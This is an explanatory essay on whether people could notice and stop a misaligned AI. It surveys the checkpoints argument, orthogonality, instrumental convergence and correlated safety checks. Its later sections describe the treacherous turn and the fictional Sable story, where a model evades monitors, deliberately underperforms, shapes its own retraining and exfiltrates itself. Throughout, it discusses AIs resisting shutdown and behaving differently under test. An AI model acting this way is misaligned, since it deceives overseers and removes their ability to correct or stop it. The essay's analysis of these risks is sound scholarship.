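# Could humans recognise and resist a misaligned AI that lacks human-like values?

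## What the assumption says and what it needs to be true

Many people assume that if an artificial intelligence (AI) acted against human interests, someone would notice and people would stop it. If this assumption is right, society can correct mistakes in building AI much as it corrects faults in other machines. Critics call the assumption a fallacy, at least for an AI far more capable than the people who would have to stop it.

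Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, expressed the assumption as a question at the Brilliant Minds conference in Stockholm in 2016. Responding to warnings about AI from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, he asked, "Don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?", as Business Insider reported in *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears*. He then described an AI moving from computer to computer while people raced to switch each one off, until they reached a last machine that they could not turn off, and dismissed this as a film plot. Gizmodo's *This is What Eric Schmidt Thinks About AI Fears* reported the same remarks and added that Google was itself working on a kill switch. Although people lose the race in Schmidt's scenario, he was confident because he judged that nothing in the world of 2016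 supported it, which is a claim about the machines of that year.

Schmidt has since voiced concern about AI himself, chiefly about its misuse. In May 2023, NDTV reported, he called the risk existential and said that AI systems could find unknown software flaws or new kinds of biology and that "evil people" might misuse such systems. In February 2025, the BBC's *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'* reported his fear that terrorists, or a state such as North Korea, would use AI for a biological attack. He also wondered, in a May 2024 interview, Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, whether to pull the plug once AI systems communicate in ways that people cannot follow. In 2016 he had expected people to use the off switch unprompted, but in December 2024 he said of AI that can improve itself that "we better have somebody with the hand on the plug", as Confino reported in *Ex–Google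 CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (2024).

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate extinction risks in which people do the damage with AI, by accident or malice, from those in which the AI itself pursues goals that clash with human interests. Schmidt's 2016 question in Stockholm was about the second kind. It concerned a *misaligned AI*, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. An AI can be misaligned without anyone having built it badly on purpose. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he had asked for, but did not want his food to turn to gold too.

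### Recognise, oppose, counter

To stop a misaligned AI, people have to *recognise* that it is a threat, *oppose* it by deciding together to act, and *counter* it with action that works. Schmidt's question covers noticing the threat and switching off the AI, but leaves out the decision to act.

Suppose a company uses an AI to run its servers, and the AI begins copying itself onto rented machines that the company does not control. If the engineers mistake the copies for routine backups, nobody raises an alarm, so the managers do not act, however willing they would have been and however good their off-switch is. If one engineer does realise what is happening, her managers might still do nothing, because they think she is mistaken or cannot face closing a service that customers pay for. Even if they believe her and cut the power the same afternoon, they will not have stopped the AI, because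 the copies on the rented machines will keep running.

A decent chance at each task can therefore leave a poor chance overall. If people had a 90 per cent chance at each, given success at the ones before, they would complete all three about 73 per cent of the time. Slow recognition and long arguments also make countering harder. An engineer who spots the copying in the first hour has one machine to deal with, but a month later there may be hundreds. In the optimists' favour, people may get more than one try. On the checkpoints argument, an AI would have to pass many points at which people could still intervene before it became unstoppable.

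### Why a clever machine need not share human concerns

*Human-like values* are the concerns most people share, such as care for others, fairness and an aversion to killing. People may naturally expect a very intelligent machine to have them too. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to values like the wrongness of killing all humans.

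The standard reply is the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A highly intelligent AI could therefore have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or of calculating pi for ever. Bostrom thinks such goals would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling a human set of values. He suggests that people find the idea hard to believe because human minds are the only ones they can compare with. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different, for example, but their minds are very similar when compared with the full range of possible minds.

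One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths, which would move it to behave well. Bostrom accepts that such truths may exist, but answers that a machine could plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them fully, and that its power over the world would come from the planning. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man may well be irrational, but he could still be a flawless planner. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

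The thesis is only about what is possible, though, and leaves open how likely any particular goal is. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which may give them concerns closer to ours than a sand-counter's would be. But nobody can infer that an AI is kind from its intelligence alone.

If a sand-counting AI kept to its beach, its indifference would hardly matter. Bostrom's companion argument, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, gives a reason to expect that it would not. An *instrumental goal* is something that an agent pursues as a means to almost any end. Take any final goal that reaches into the future:

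- An AI that is still running next year can do more for the goal than one that people have switched off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown.
- If people rewrite the goal, the AI will stop serving the present one, so it has a reason to prevent the edit. For software that can copy itself, Bostrom thinks this matters more than the survival of any one copy.
- Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would help with nearly everything, the sand included.

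Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an AI uses. An AI whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could finish them and then keep using resources to check that there really were 32, as long as it gave up nothing it valued by doing so. In Bostrom's account, people are both potential threats to such an AI and a source of physical resources.

Bostrom qualifies the argument in ways that popular versions tend to leave out. An AI that has no easy way to gain resources, or that faces rivals of similar strength, may not find expansion worthwhile. An AI may also do best by cooperating for as long as cooperation serves its goals, which is the starting point of the scenario he later named the treacherous turn.

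Instrumental convergence also helps observers somewhat. If very different goals lead to the same few intermediate ones, observers know roughly what to look for, such as unexplained copies of the AI, hoarded computing power and resistance to being edited, even if they don't know the final goal. Bostrom writes that one can predict that a superintelligence would pursue these intermediate goals, but not the specific actions it would take, and that it might find methods that do not readily occur to people.

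### Signs that an indifferent AI might not give

People judge whether someone is dangerous largely by motive and manner, looking for anger, a grudge, unease after a lie or signs of guilt. All of these depend on human emotions, which an AI doesn't need in order to do harm. Bostrom compares instrumental goals to filing a tax return, which people do quite reliably to avoid trouble, without any inner drive to do it. An AI could disable a monitoring program in much the same way, without malice and so without making threats beforehand or feeling remorse afterwards.

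In Schmidt's version of the scenario, computers "want to destroy us". People are fairly good at imagining enemies like that, but an AI could harm people without hostility, just as a developer who drains a pond has nothing against the frogs. Bostrom traces the mistake of expecting an enemy to a habit of reading human motives into things that lack them. In an example he repeats from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the cover artists of old science-fiction magazines gave an alien species their own tastes when they drew bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses.

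It is just as easy to make the opposite error and trust an AI because it is polite. A language model writes courteous and apologetic text because its training favoured such text, so its courtesy is weak evidence of what it will do when courtesy conflicts with its goal. Observers then have to rely on its conduct, such as which commands it runs, what it spends and whether its reports match the results. Conduct can be very good evidence, often better than a person's face, but an AI has a reason to hide that evidence if it can work out who is watching and what they check.

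### Three levels of AI, and the worst case

Whether people could stop an AI depends heavily on which AI it is, and arguments about the assumption often shift between three levels.

*Agents* are AI systems that take actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, over many steps. Companies already use them. Other systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo, are superhuman in one field and useless outside it. AlphaGo was leading the champion Lee Sedol by three games to one when Meyer wrote *Google's Schmidt Sees AI Evolution As 'Natural' Despite Job Displacement* (2016). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

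No system known today is a superintelligence. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), written for the evaluation nonprofit METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and harder to measure. The gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding, but METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new tests of AI useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data gathered inside OpenAI and Google that agents do far worse on messy real work than benchmark charts suggest.

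How long that will hold is uncertain. The usual argument for superintelligence, which Swoboda and colleagues trace to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, is that an AI able to improve itself would get better at doing so, and could quickly surpass human ability. There is some evidence that AI is speeding up AI development, though people are still in charge of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent several weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, used mainly as an assistant to human researchers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the figure properly.

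The *worst case* is an AI far more capable than people, indifferent to their survival and able to conceal its aims. Concealment makes the AI harder to recognise, and also harder to oppose, because people who see no clear threat will not agree to make the sacrifices needed to stop it. Its superior capability makes it harder to counter. Its indifference removes the emotional signs that people might notice and any scruple that might hold it back.

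Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an argument that people would find it virtually impossible to regain control from a superintelligence once it acted against them. That conclusion rests largely on defining a superintelligence as much better than people at nearly everything, including strategy and persuasion. People still disagree about whether an AI could become that capable without being stopped on the way, and about how far intelligence would make up for what it lacked at the start, such as hands, factories and its own power supply.

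### How to read the cases

Nobody can run the worst case as an experiment, so only partial tests exist. Each is relevant to one or more of the tasks at some level of AI.

| Case | Task it mainly tests | AI involved |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoints argument | All three | The path from today's agents to superintelligence |
| The treacherous turn | Recognise | Superintelligence, in argument only |
| Matches at chess and Go | Counter | Superhuman in one field |
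| Experiments in finding a hidden goal | Recognise | Today's models |
| The agent break-ins of 2026 | Recognise | Today's agents |
| Persuasion trials | Oppose | Today's models |
| Studies of fighting an escaped AI | Counter | Hypothetical |
| The pauses of 2026 | Oppose | Today's agents |

People's failures with present-day agents are better evidence about more capable agents than their successes are. If people fail to notice what a present-day agent is doing, they will probably also miss what a more capable and more secretive one is doing. Failures caused by carelessness are an exception. A company that left its logs unread because it expected no trouble can start reading them, and people who believe their lives are at stake will try harder than people supervising a routine test.

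Successes against weaker AIs are less reliable evidence about stronger ones, since the method may have worked only because the AI was weak. An investigator who catches a model by reading its written plans learns little about how to catch one that doesn't write its plans down. A safeguard that doesn't depend on the AI's mistakes is more useful. For example, cutting a computer's power stops the program on it, however intelligent, unless the program is also running somewhere else.

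## The argument that people would pull the plug

Eric Schmidt's question about people noticing a rogue AI and switching it off is part of a longer argument, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed from essays and interviews in the popular press. They call it the checkpoints for intervention argument. Its defenders grant that the idea of a superintelligence makes sense, that somebody may build one, and that its goals may clash with human values. They still think people would have several chances to stop such an AI before it could threaten everyone.

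Swoboda and colleagues list five of these *checkpoints*:

- building a superintelligent AI, or deciding not to
- giving up control over the resources that it needs to exist and function
- developing a fully automated economy
- granting it access to weapons of mass destruction or biological weapons
- shutting it down if it begins to pose a threat

The next premise is that people who reach any checkpoint have a chance to prevent or reduce the danger. The conclusion is that humans can prevent an existential threat from superintelligence if they make appropriate decisions at these checkpoints.

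That conclusion is only about what people can do. The popular assumption that they would do it also requires them to recognise that they have reached a checkpoint and agree to use it. Recognition may be harder than the list suggests, because few of these decisions would be clearly identified as checkpoints. A company might let an AI order its spare parts, later sign its electricity contracts, and later still hire its repair crews, without anyone discussing whether to give up control over resources.

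### "Don't build one"

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gives the shortest version of this argument. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he concedes that one can always imagine a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer", and offers a straightforward remedy: "Don't build one."

The line comes near the end of a longer argument. Pinker describes intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, so a superhumanly intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone. Humans want to, he argues, because natural selection made them competitive. He also does not accept that enough intelligence can solve any problem. A real system has to learn about people and objects by interacting with them, one domain at a time and only as fast as events unfold, so a faster chip would not speed up the learning. Without human cooperation, he writes, a power-hungry AI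 would remain "an impotent brain in a vat".

He thinks the story of an AI that wrecks the world by following a badly stated goal is self-refuting. It requires that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. It also requires that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would fail to understand what its makers had meant.

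The point about the machine is weak because, as Pinker himself says, being smart is different from wanting something. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an AI might recognise what its designers really want and still follow the objectives they gave it. Pinker answers that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. But an AI could balance its goals expertly even if human welfare were not one of them.

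His point about people is better, since developers do test their systems. Whether testing would save people depends on what the tests can reveal, and Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

Pinker's most durable argument is that a society's institutions can keep it from adopting a technology for decades, even when it could easily build it. Rich democracies have long had the means to put a government camera in every bar and bedroom, but they lack the will to do it and the power to force it on a public used to saying what it likes. The comparison with AI is limited, because voters can see a camera, and a country doesn't fall behind its rivals by choosing not to install them.

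Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term *safety tax* for whatever people must give up to make a system safe, often performance. They observe that AI at the level of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, but that "let's only build 2010-level AI" is no use as a safety plan, because more advanced AI is much more tempting and too many actors would gain by building it.

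Everybody would also have to hold back. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people). If each of 72 builders were 99 per cent certain to refrain from building a dangerous superintelligence, and each decided independently, the chance that all of them refrained would be about 48 per cent (0.99⁷²). This is not a forecast, since few if any of those projects were close to building one and governments could restrain many builders at once, but it shows that universal restraint is harder to achieve than it sounds.

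### A slower and more physical version

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that one species has wiped out another by competing with it for the same resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment. They argue that none of these applies to today's AI, because people supply its power and chips, it cannot hunt anyone, and people control its effect on the climate. Before an AI could do without humans, they argue, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and people could reconsider at each major step.

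Richards and colleagues also call these checkpoints red flags, and infer that people will know in advance when extinction by AI is becoming a more credible concern. They accept that AI could cause extinction, but think this too unlikely to be a global priority alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

The inference has some force, because nobody could hide a fully automated mining industry. But people might well not take it as a warning. Governments would more likely present the first fully automated mine as a gain in productivity.

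Richards and colleagues also consider whether a superintelligent AI could manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They recommend defending against the manipulation that AI already makes possible, with training and software like those used against phishing emails. They say that trying to predict a superintelligence's tactics yields no concrete measures. This is reasonable advice about where to start, but it gives no reason to think the defences would work against an AI far more persuasive than a scammer.

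### Before and after superintelligence

Swoboda and colleagues judge the five checkpoints by whether they come before or after somebody builds a superintelligence. Only the decision to build it comes before, and they don't find the other four promising. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion with impersonations, and break into military networks using software flaws that nobody else had found. Nobody would need to give it access to weapons. It might also copy itself elsewhere and embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that pulling the plug would hurt everyone.

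Rendall and colleagues also call it a fallacy that people can pull the plug if things go wrong. They add that a superintelligence might persuade people to leave it plugged in, and they quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines an AI sending its source code to foreign governments and promising to help them achieve world domination. They compare humans controlling an unwilling superintelligence to small children controlling an adult.

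Swoboda and colleagues see the decision to build as a better point at which to stop a dangerous AI, but only if people recognise the danger and cooperate to prevent it. Both are doubtful. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and tools for examining a model's inner workings can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Progress can also come in jumps, so experts may not agree that a particular model is dangerous until it exists. Companies have a commercial reason to play down the danger, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023.

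Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind a rival. Those officials would have recognised the danger and gone ahead anyway.

The other checkpoints may not all come later. Governments and companies could automate ports and mines long before anyone built a superintelligence, when they would be deciding only about ordinary, limited machines. But Richards and colleagues expect robotics to keep lagging well behind software. If they are right, a superintelligence might still depend on human workers when it arrived, which supports their case. But it would also already be advising people when they decided whether to build the robot factories, which weakens their case.

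Despite the talk of a fallacy, Pinker and his critics agree that people have their best chance of stopping a superintelligence before it becomes one. Rendall and colleagues write that this would be the only chance. Pinker also advises acting then but, unlike them, says that doing so is straightforward.

Rendall and colleagues say that experts disagree about whether people are likely to detect a misaligned AI before it is in control. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar split among 111 AI experts over the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Thirty-five per cent agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93, industry staff 2.71 and AI safety researchers 1.29.

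The figures are rough because only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and there were only about ten safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the main reason for expecting an AI to resist shutdown. Perhaps people who are relaxed about the off-switch have not met the argument that an AI would resist it. Or perhaps the people who find that argument convincing are the ones who go on to study AI safety.

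### Checks that fail together

Five chances to catch a dangerous AI would be plenty if slipping past one check made an AI no more likely to slip past the next. Suppose, to use an invented number, that each check catches 70 per cent of dangerous AIs. An AI would then get past a single check 30 per cent of the time, and past all five 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 of the time, which is 0.24 per cent, or about one in 400.

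Now suppose that 20 per cent of dangerous AIs can defeat every check, perhaps because they are very good at seeming harmless. The checks still miss only 0.24 per cent of the other 80 per cent, so the total missed is about 20.2 per cent. More checks, or better ones of the same kind, would hardly change this total.

| Checks (illustration) | Share of AIs that defeat every check | Total missed |
|---|---|---|
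| Five, each catching 70% of the rest | 0% | 0.24% |
| Five, each catching 70% of the rest | 20% | 20.2% |
| Ten, each catching 70% of the rest | 20% | 20.0% |
| Five, each catching 90% of the rest | 20% | 20.0% |
| Five, each catching 70% of the rest | 10% | 10.2% |

Testing the checks separately would not expose the problem. If each check caught 87.5 per cent of the AIs it could catch at all, it would catch 70 per cent of all the AIs, the same as in the reassuring case. About 20 per cent would still get past all five.

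Dung and Mai make the same point about alignment techniques, which developers use to make AI systems safe. If ten techniques each failed a tenth of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If they always failed together, they would all fail one time in ten, so using ten would be no safer than using one. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though they also differ notably.

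Their analysis is theoretical and does not cover off-switches, but two of the seven conditions also apply to the checkpoints. One is people's unwillingness or inability to bear the safety tax. A government that builds an AI because it fears a rival will be tempted by the same fear to give the AI more resources and then connect it to weapons. The other is a sudden jump in capability, which could carry an AI past several checkpoints before people had time to review it. Deception could also defeat several checks at once. If an AI had convinced its developers that it was harmless, the power company would probably take their word for it and connect the AI.

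Some checks share fewer weaknesses. A shortage of robots would limit an AI even if nobody had recognised that it was misaligned, and a physical lock on a weapon does not depend on an AI company's good judgement. The checkpoints argument is much stronger where the checks would have to fail for different reasons.

A link between checks can also help people, if a scare at one makes everyone more careful at the next. In a 2019 interview quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said he expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and presumed that people would learn from the smaller failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how it will fail. That uncertainty is a good reason to prepare early, but it doesn't show that Shah is wrong.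 The two sides therefore need to settle what could make several checks fail together, which matters much more than how many checks there are.

### Whether the definition assumes the conclusion

A sceptic can accuse the critics of a fallacy too. If *superintelligence* simply means something that outwits everyone, then by definition nobody could outwit it, and this proves nothing about the world.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers only cognitive performance, and an agent can think better than its opponents and still lose. A brilliant general without an army, for example, can lose to a mediocre one with tanks. To conclude that people could not stop an AI that thinks far better than they do, the critics must also assume that it would find a way past every obstacle people could put in front of it. That may be true, but it does not follow from the definition.

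Some writers do slide from the modest meaning to the stronger one. Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who say a superintelligence would have the powers people have traditionally ascribed to gods. They then suggest that humans wondering whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. No evidence could count against this claim if the AI has no known limits.

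In a related complaint, the political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can "constructively define" something that by hypothesis nobody can currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have conceived of viruses, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This answers anyone who dismisses the danger because it is strange, but it doesn't make the danger any easier to define.

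Fearon also takes a better approach, which is to consider specific ways in which a superintelligence might neutralise a nuclear arsenal, such as finding an enemy's submarines. He argues that the enemy could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts disagree, but evidence can help to settle this dispute, unlike a dispute about what a godlike AI could do.

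Sceptics also sometimes assume their own conclusion. Pinker argues that a brain in a vat is impotent "without the cooperation of humans", but people already cooperate with AI systems by running their code and acting on their advice. The dispute is over whether people would stop in time. Similarly, sceptics who say that every checkpoint is a chance to intervene assume that people are still making the decisions.

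Another objection is that the word *intelligence* is too vague for the comparison to mean anything. In an essay for Persuasion, an online magazine, a veteran of the computer industry argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty or virtue than a measurable quantity. Pinker similarly calls it "a contraption of gadgets". Critics of the pull-the-plug argument can accept this, because an AI that was better than any human team at finding software flaws, raising money and persuading people would be very hard to stop even if nobody could give it an IQ. Bostrom's definition refers to performance in many domains, so it doesn't need a single scale.

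The *Persuasion* essayist also argues that runaway self-improvement is impossible, because virtually all real processes eventually stop improving. AI would presumably level off too, but it could do so far above human ability, so the argument counts only against unlimited improvement.

### The worst case and the likely case

Even if people would certainly fail in the worst case, their overall chance of failing also depends on how probable that case is. An argument about what a superintelligence could do has almost no bearing on that probability.

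*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a formula that keeps these questions apart. It divides the probability of doom, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment, into steps:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ is the chance that it then takes over, p₃ is the chance that its goals are misaligned, and p₄ is the chance that people cannot correct it even though it is well aligned.

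Suppose two people agree that transformative AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and that once here it would have a 90 per cent chance of taking over. Both therefore think people would probably fail to pull the plug. For simplicity, p₄ is taken to be zero. If one of them puts the chance of misalignment at 2 per cent, her probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.02, or 0.9 per cent. If the other puts it at 50 per cent, his is 22.5 per cent. His estimate is 25 times hers, entirely because they disagree about the chance of misalignment.

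Sceptics can also make the mistake of multiplying probabilities as if they were independent. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe an argument that AI could become an existential risk only if many separate conditions held. Five independent conditions, each with an even chance, would all hold about 3 per cent of the time. But if the first made the other four nearly certain, all five would hold close to 50 per cent of the time. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy object that AI is already harmful and that even a benign machine is dangerous in the wrong hands. This is true of misuse, but the argument is about whether AI could become an existential risk.

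Richards and colleagues compare worrying about rogue superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, so any chance of it above zero outweighs everything else. The comparison fits someone who argues from the worst case alone, but not someone who thinks the chance is several per cent. That is higher than the yearly chance of a house fire, which people routinely insure against.

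Rendall and colleagues base their case on both the stakes and the odds. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50 per cent or more. The survey measured opinion, and its question was not confined to superintelligence. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk, or that it poses none.

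### What each side has not proved

The best sceptical case is that people probably would not have to defeat a superintelligence, because progress would be gradual enough for them to correct weaker systems first. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued this. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract his reasoning and that of other guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and two people checked a sample of the results. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them. The assistant would block the attempt much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread so quickly through the industry that nobody would gain a lasting lead.

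This makes a serious case when combined with Shah's account of smaller failures and the physical obstacles that Richards and colleagues describe. People would have AIs of similar ability on their side and years of practice on weaker ones, and the misaligned AI would still lack factories of its own. No single trick would obviously defeat all of those defences. The argument's weak point is that the defending AIs might share a fault with the misaligned one, particularly if the same companies had trained both by the same methods.

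Koçak and colleagues set out the opposing argument of Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. People can recover from an ordinary security failure, he argues, but they get no second chance after extinction. He concludes that nobody can guarantee safety for ever. He may well be right, but nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand for ever either, and that does not make its collapse likely.

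LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology, and neither considers extinction acceptable. Koçak and colleagues trace the two men's disagreement to forecasts and beliefs about causes, such as how fast AI capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

The critics have not yet proved that better thinking would overcome every physical and social obstacle, or that a misaligned AI would be likely to reach that level without people stopping it first. The sceptics still need to prove that dangerous AIs would reveal themselves while they were weak, through failures that people could survive and would act on. Ordinary software faults often come to light that way, but an AI that deliberately behaved well while people could still stop it would not produce those early failures.

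## The scenario of an AI that behaves well until it can win

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, then starts acting on its own goals once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom leads up to this idea with a story in which careful people follow good evidence to a fatal conclusion.

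In the story, a driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AIs' poor judgement, so engineers build smarter ones, which make fewer errors. After years of this, people conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer. A research group then develops a general AI that can improve itself. They test it in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment, where it cooperates more reliably as it gets smarter. Anyone still worried has to argue against a long run of false alarms, a clear trend, a large industry and excellent test results. The researchers let the AI out, and once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning or provocation.

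The people in the story read the data correctly. Greater intelligence makes a weak AI safer because it makes fewer mistakes, but it makes a strong one more dangerous because it no longer needs people's consent. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes two abilities that could cause this change. One is the ability to take what it wants by force, without which an AI may do better by trading with people. The other is the ability to resist its operators when they try to shut it down or change its goals, and until an AI can do that, it has a reason to seem friendly.

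### What a clean record is worth

An unsafe AI that understood its position would try to pass its safety tests, because its developers would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. Since a safe AI would pass them too, a clean record is evidence of safety only if an unsafe AI would sometimes fail.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new AI is equally likely to be safe or an impostor, and that it passes 100 independent tests, as a safe AI always would. If impostors reveal themselves in 5 per cent of tests, the chance that this AI is an impostor falls from 50 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If they reveal themselves in only 1 per cent of tests, it falls to about 27 per cent. If they never do, it stays at 50 per cent however many tests the AI passes. Smarter impostors would probably reveal themselves less often, so the same test record is weaker evidence of safety for a more capable AI. An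 impostor that can tell tests from real use would reveal itself least often during tests.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think testing has a deeper limit. In a passage that a commenter quotes in the LessWrong discussion *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine checking whether a colleague named Bob would make a trustworthy dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good conduct there is a poor guide to what he would do with an army.

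A participant who works on AI alignment replied that there would be many Bobs. Companies would trust each generation of AI with somewhat more responsibility, from an intern's work to a manager's, and perhaps eventually with running a town and then a province. The last Bob would be a surprise only if every earlier one had hidden its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The participant thinks this is possible but highly unlikely, which implies a slip rate well above zero.

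In some of Bostrom's variants, though, the AI has nothing to hide at first. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy might sincerely give helpful answers, show a delightful personality and earn money. Later it realises that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would please him more. An investigator who could read its mind in the early years would have found only a wish to please. Another AI might accept its own shutdown because it expects the programmers to give its successor a similar goal. It might even malfunction on purpose, so that the engineers who examined it would think they had learned something and trust the next system more.

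### Sable

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI argues that AI progress will not stop at human level, and that a superintelligence would very likely be goal-directed and pursue the wrong goals. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build one with anything like today's methods, but thinks governments could prevent this by acting aggressively enough. In *Book Review*, Alexander (2025) puts MIRI's estimate of the chance of extinction at roughly 95 to 99 per cent and his own at under 25 per cent.

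SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells the book's fictional example chapter by chapter. A company called Galvanic trains Sable, a model that reasons in numbers instead of words and performs better the more chips it runs on. Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematics. Sable's reasoning changes into a form that the company's monitoring programs cannot interpret, and it concludes that it could achieve more without its constraints. It arranges its work so that the next morning's routine retraining will build its plan into later versions, and it leaves a famous problem unsolved to avoid attention.

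Galvanic is pleased and releases Sable to customers. Copies of Sable then steal the model's files, gather money and human helpers, hold back rival AI projects and start a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI for medicine and labour. About three years after the overnight run, Sable makes itself superintelligent, and humanity dies out.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sees the obstacles Sable faced as points where people could have made a takeover harder. At several of these points, people could also have noticed the takeover.

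| Stage | What people could have noticed | What they do in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight run | Monitors can no longer follow the reasoning | Look at the results and approve them |
| Theft of the files | A copy of the model leaving the company | Miss it |
| Expansion | Advanced cyberattacks | Blame human hackers |
| Pandemic | A researcher who says an AI gave him the idea | Arrest him and look no further |
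| Aftermath | Growing dependence on one AI | Give it more chips and robots |

Kraus finds it implausible that Galvanic would do no real safety testing on a model that could solve the most famous open problem in mathematics, that governments would have no meaningful rules, and that nobody would suspect an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, on the book's website, they call the carelessness "one of the weakest points in the story", but they expect real companies to blunder sooner and more often. They think the point of no return is Galvanic's decision to carry on despite the warning signs. On that view, only the clue in the first row of the table comes early enough to help, and only Galvanic's staff could have seen it.

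They also say that a careful company would shut Sable down at the first sign of trouble, perhaps try a few other plans, and give up if the signs came back. A less careful one would keep trying cleverer ideas until the signs stopped. That would be dangerous because the company could have taught the AI to hide the signs instead of making it safe.

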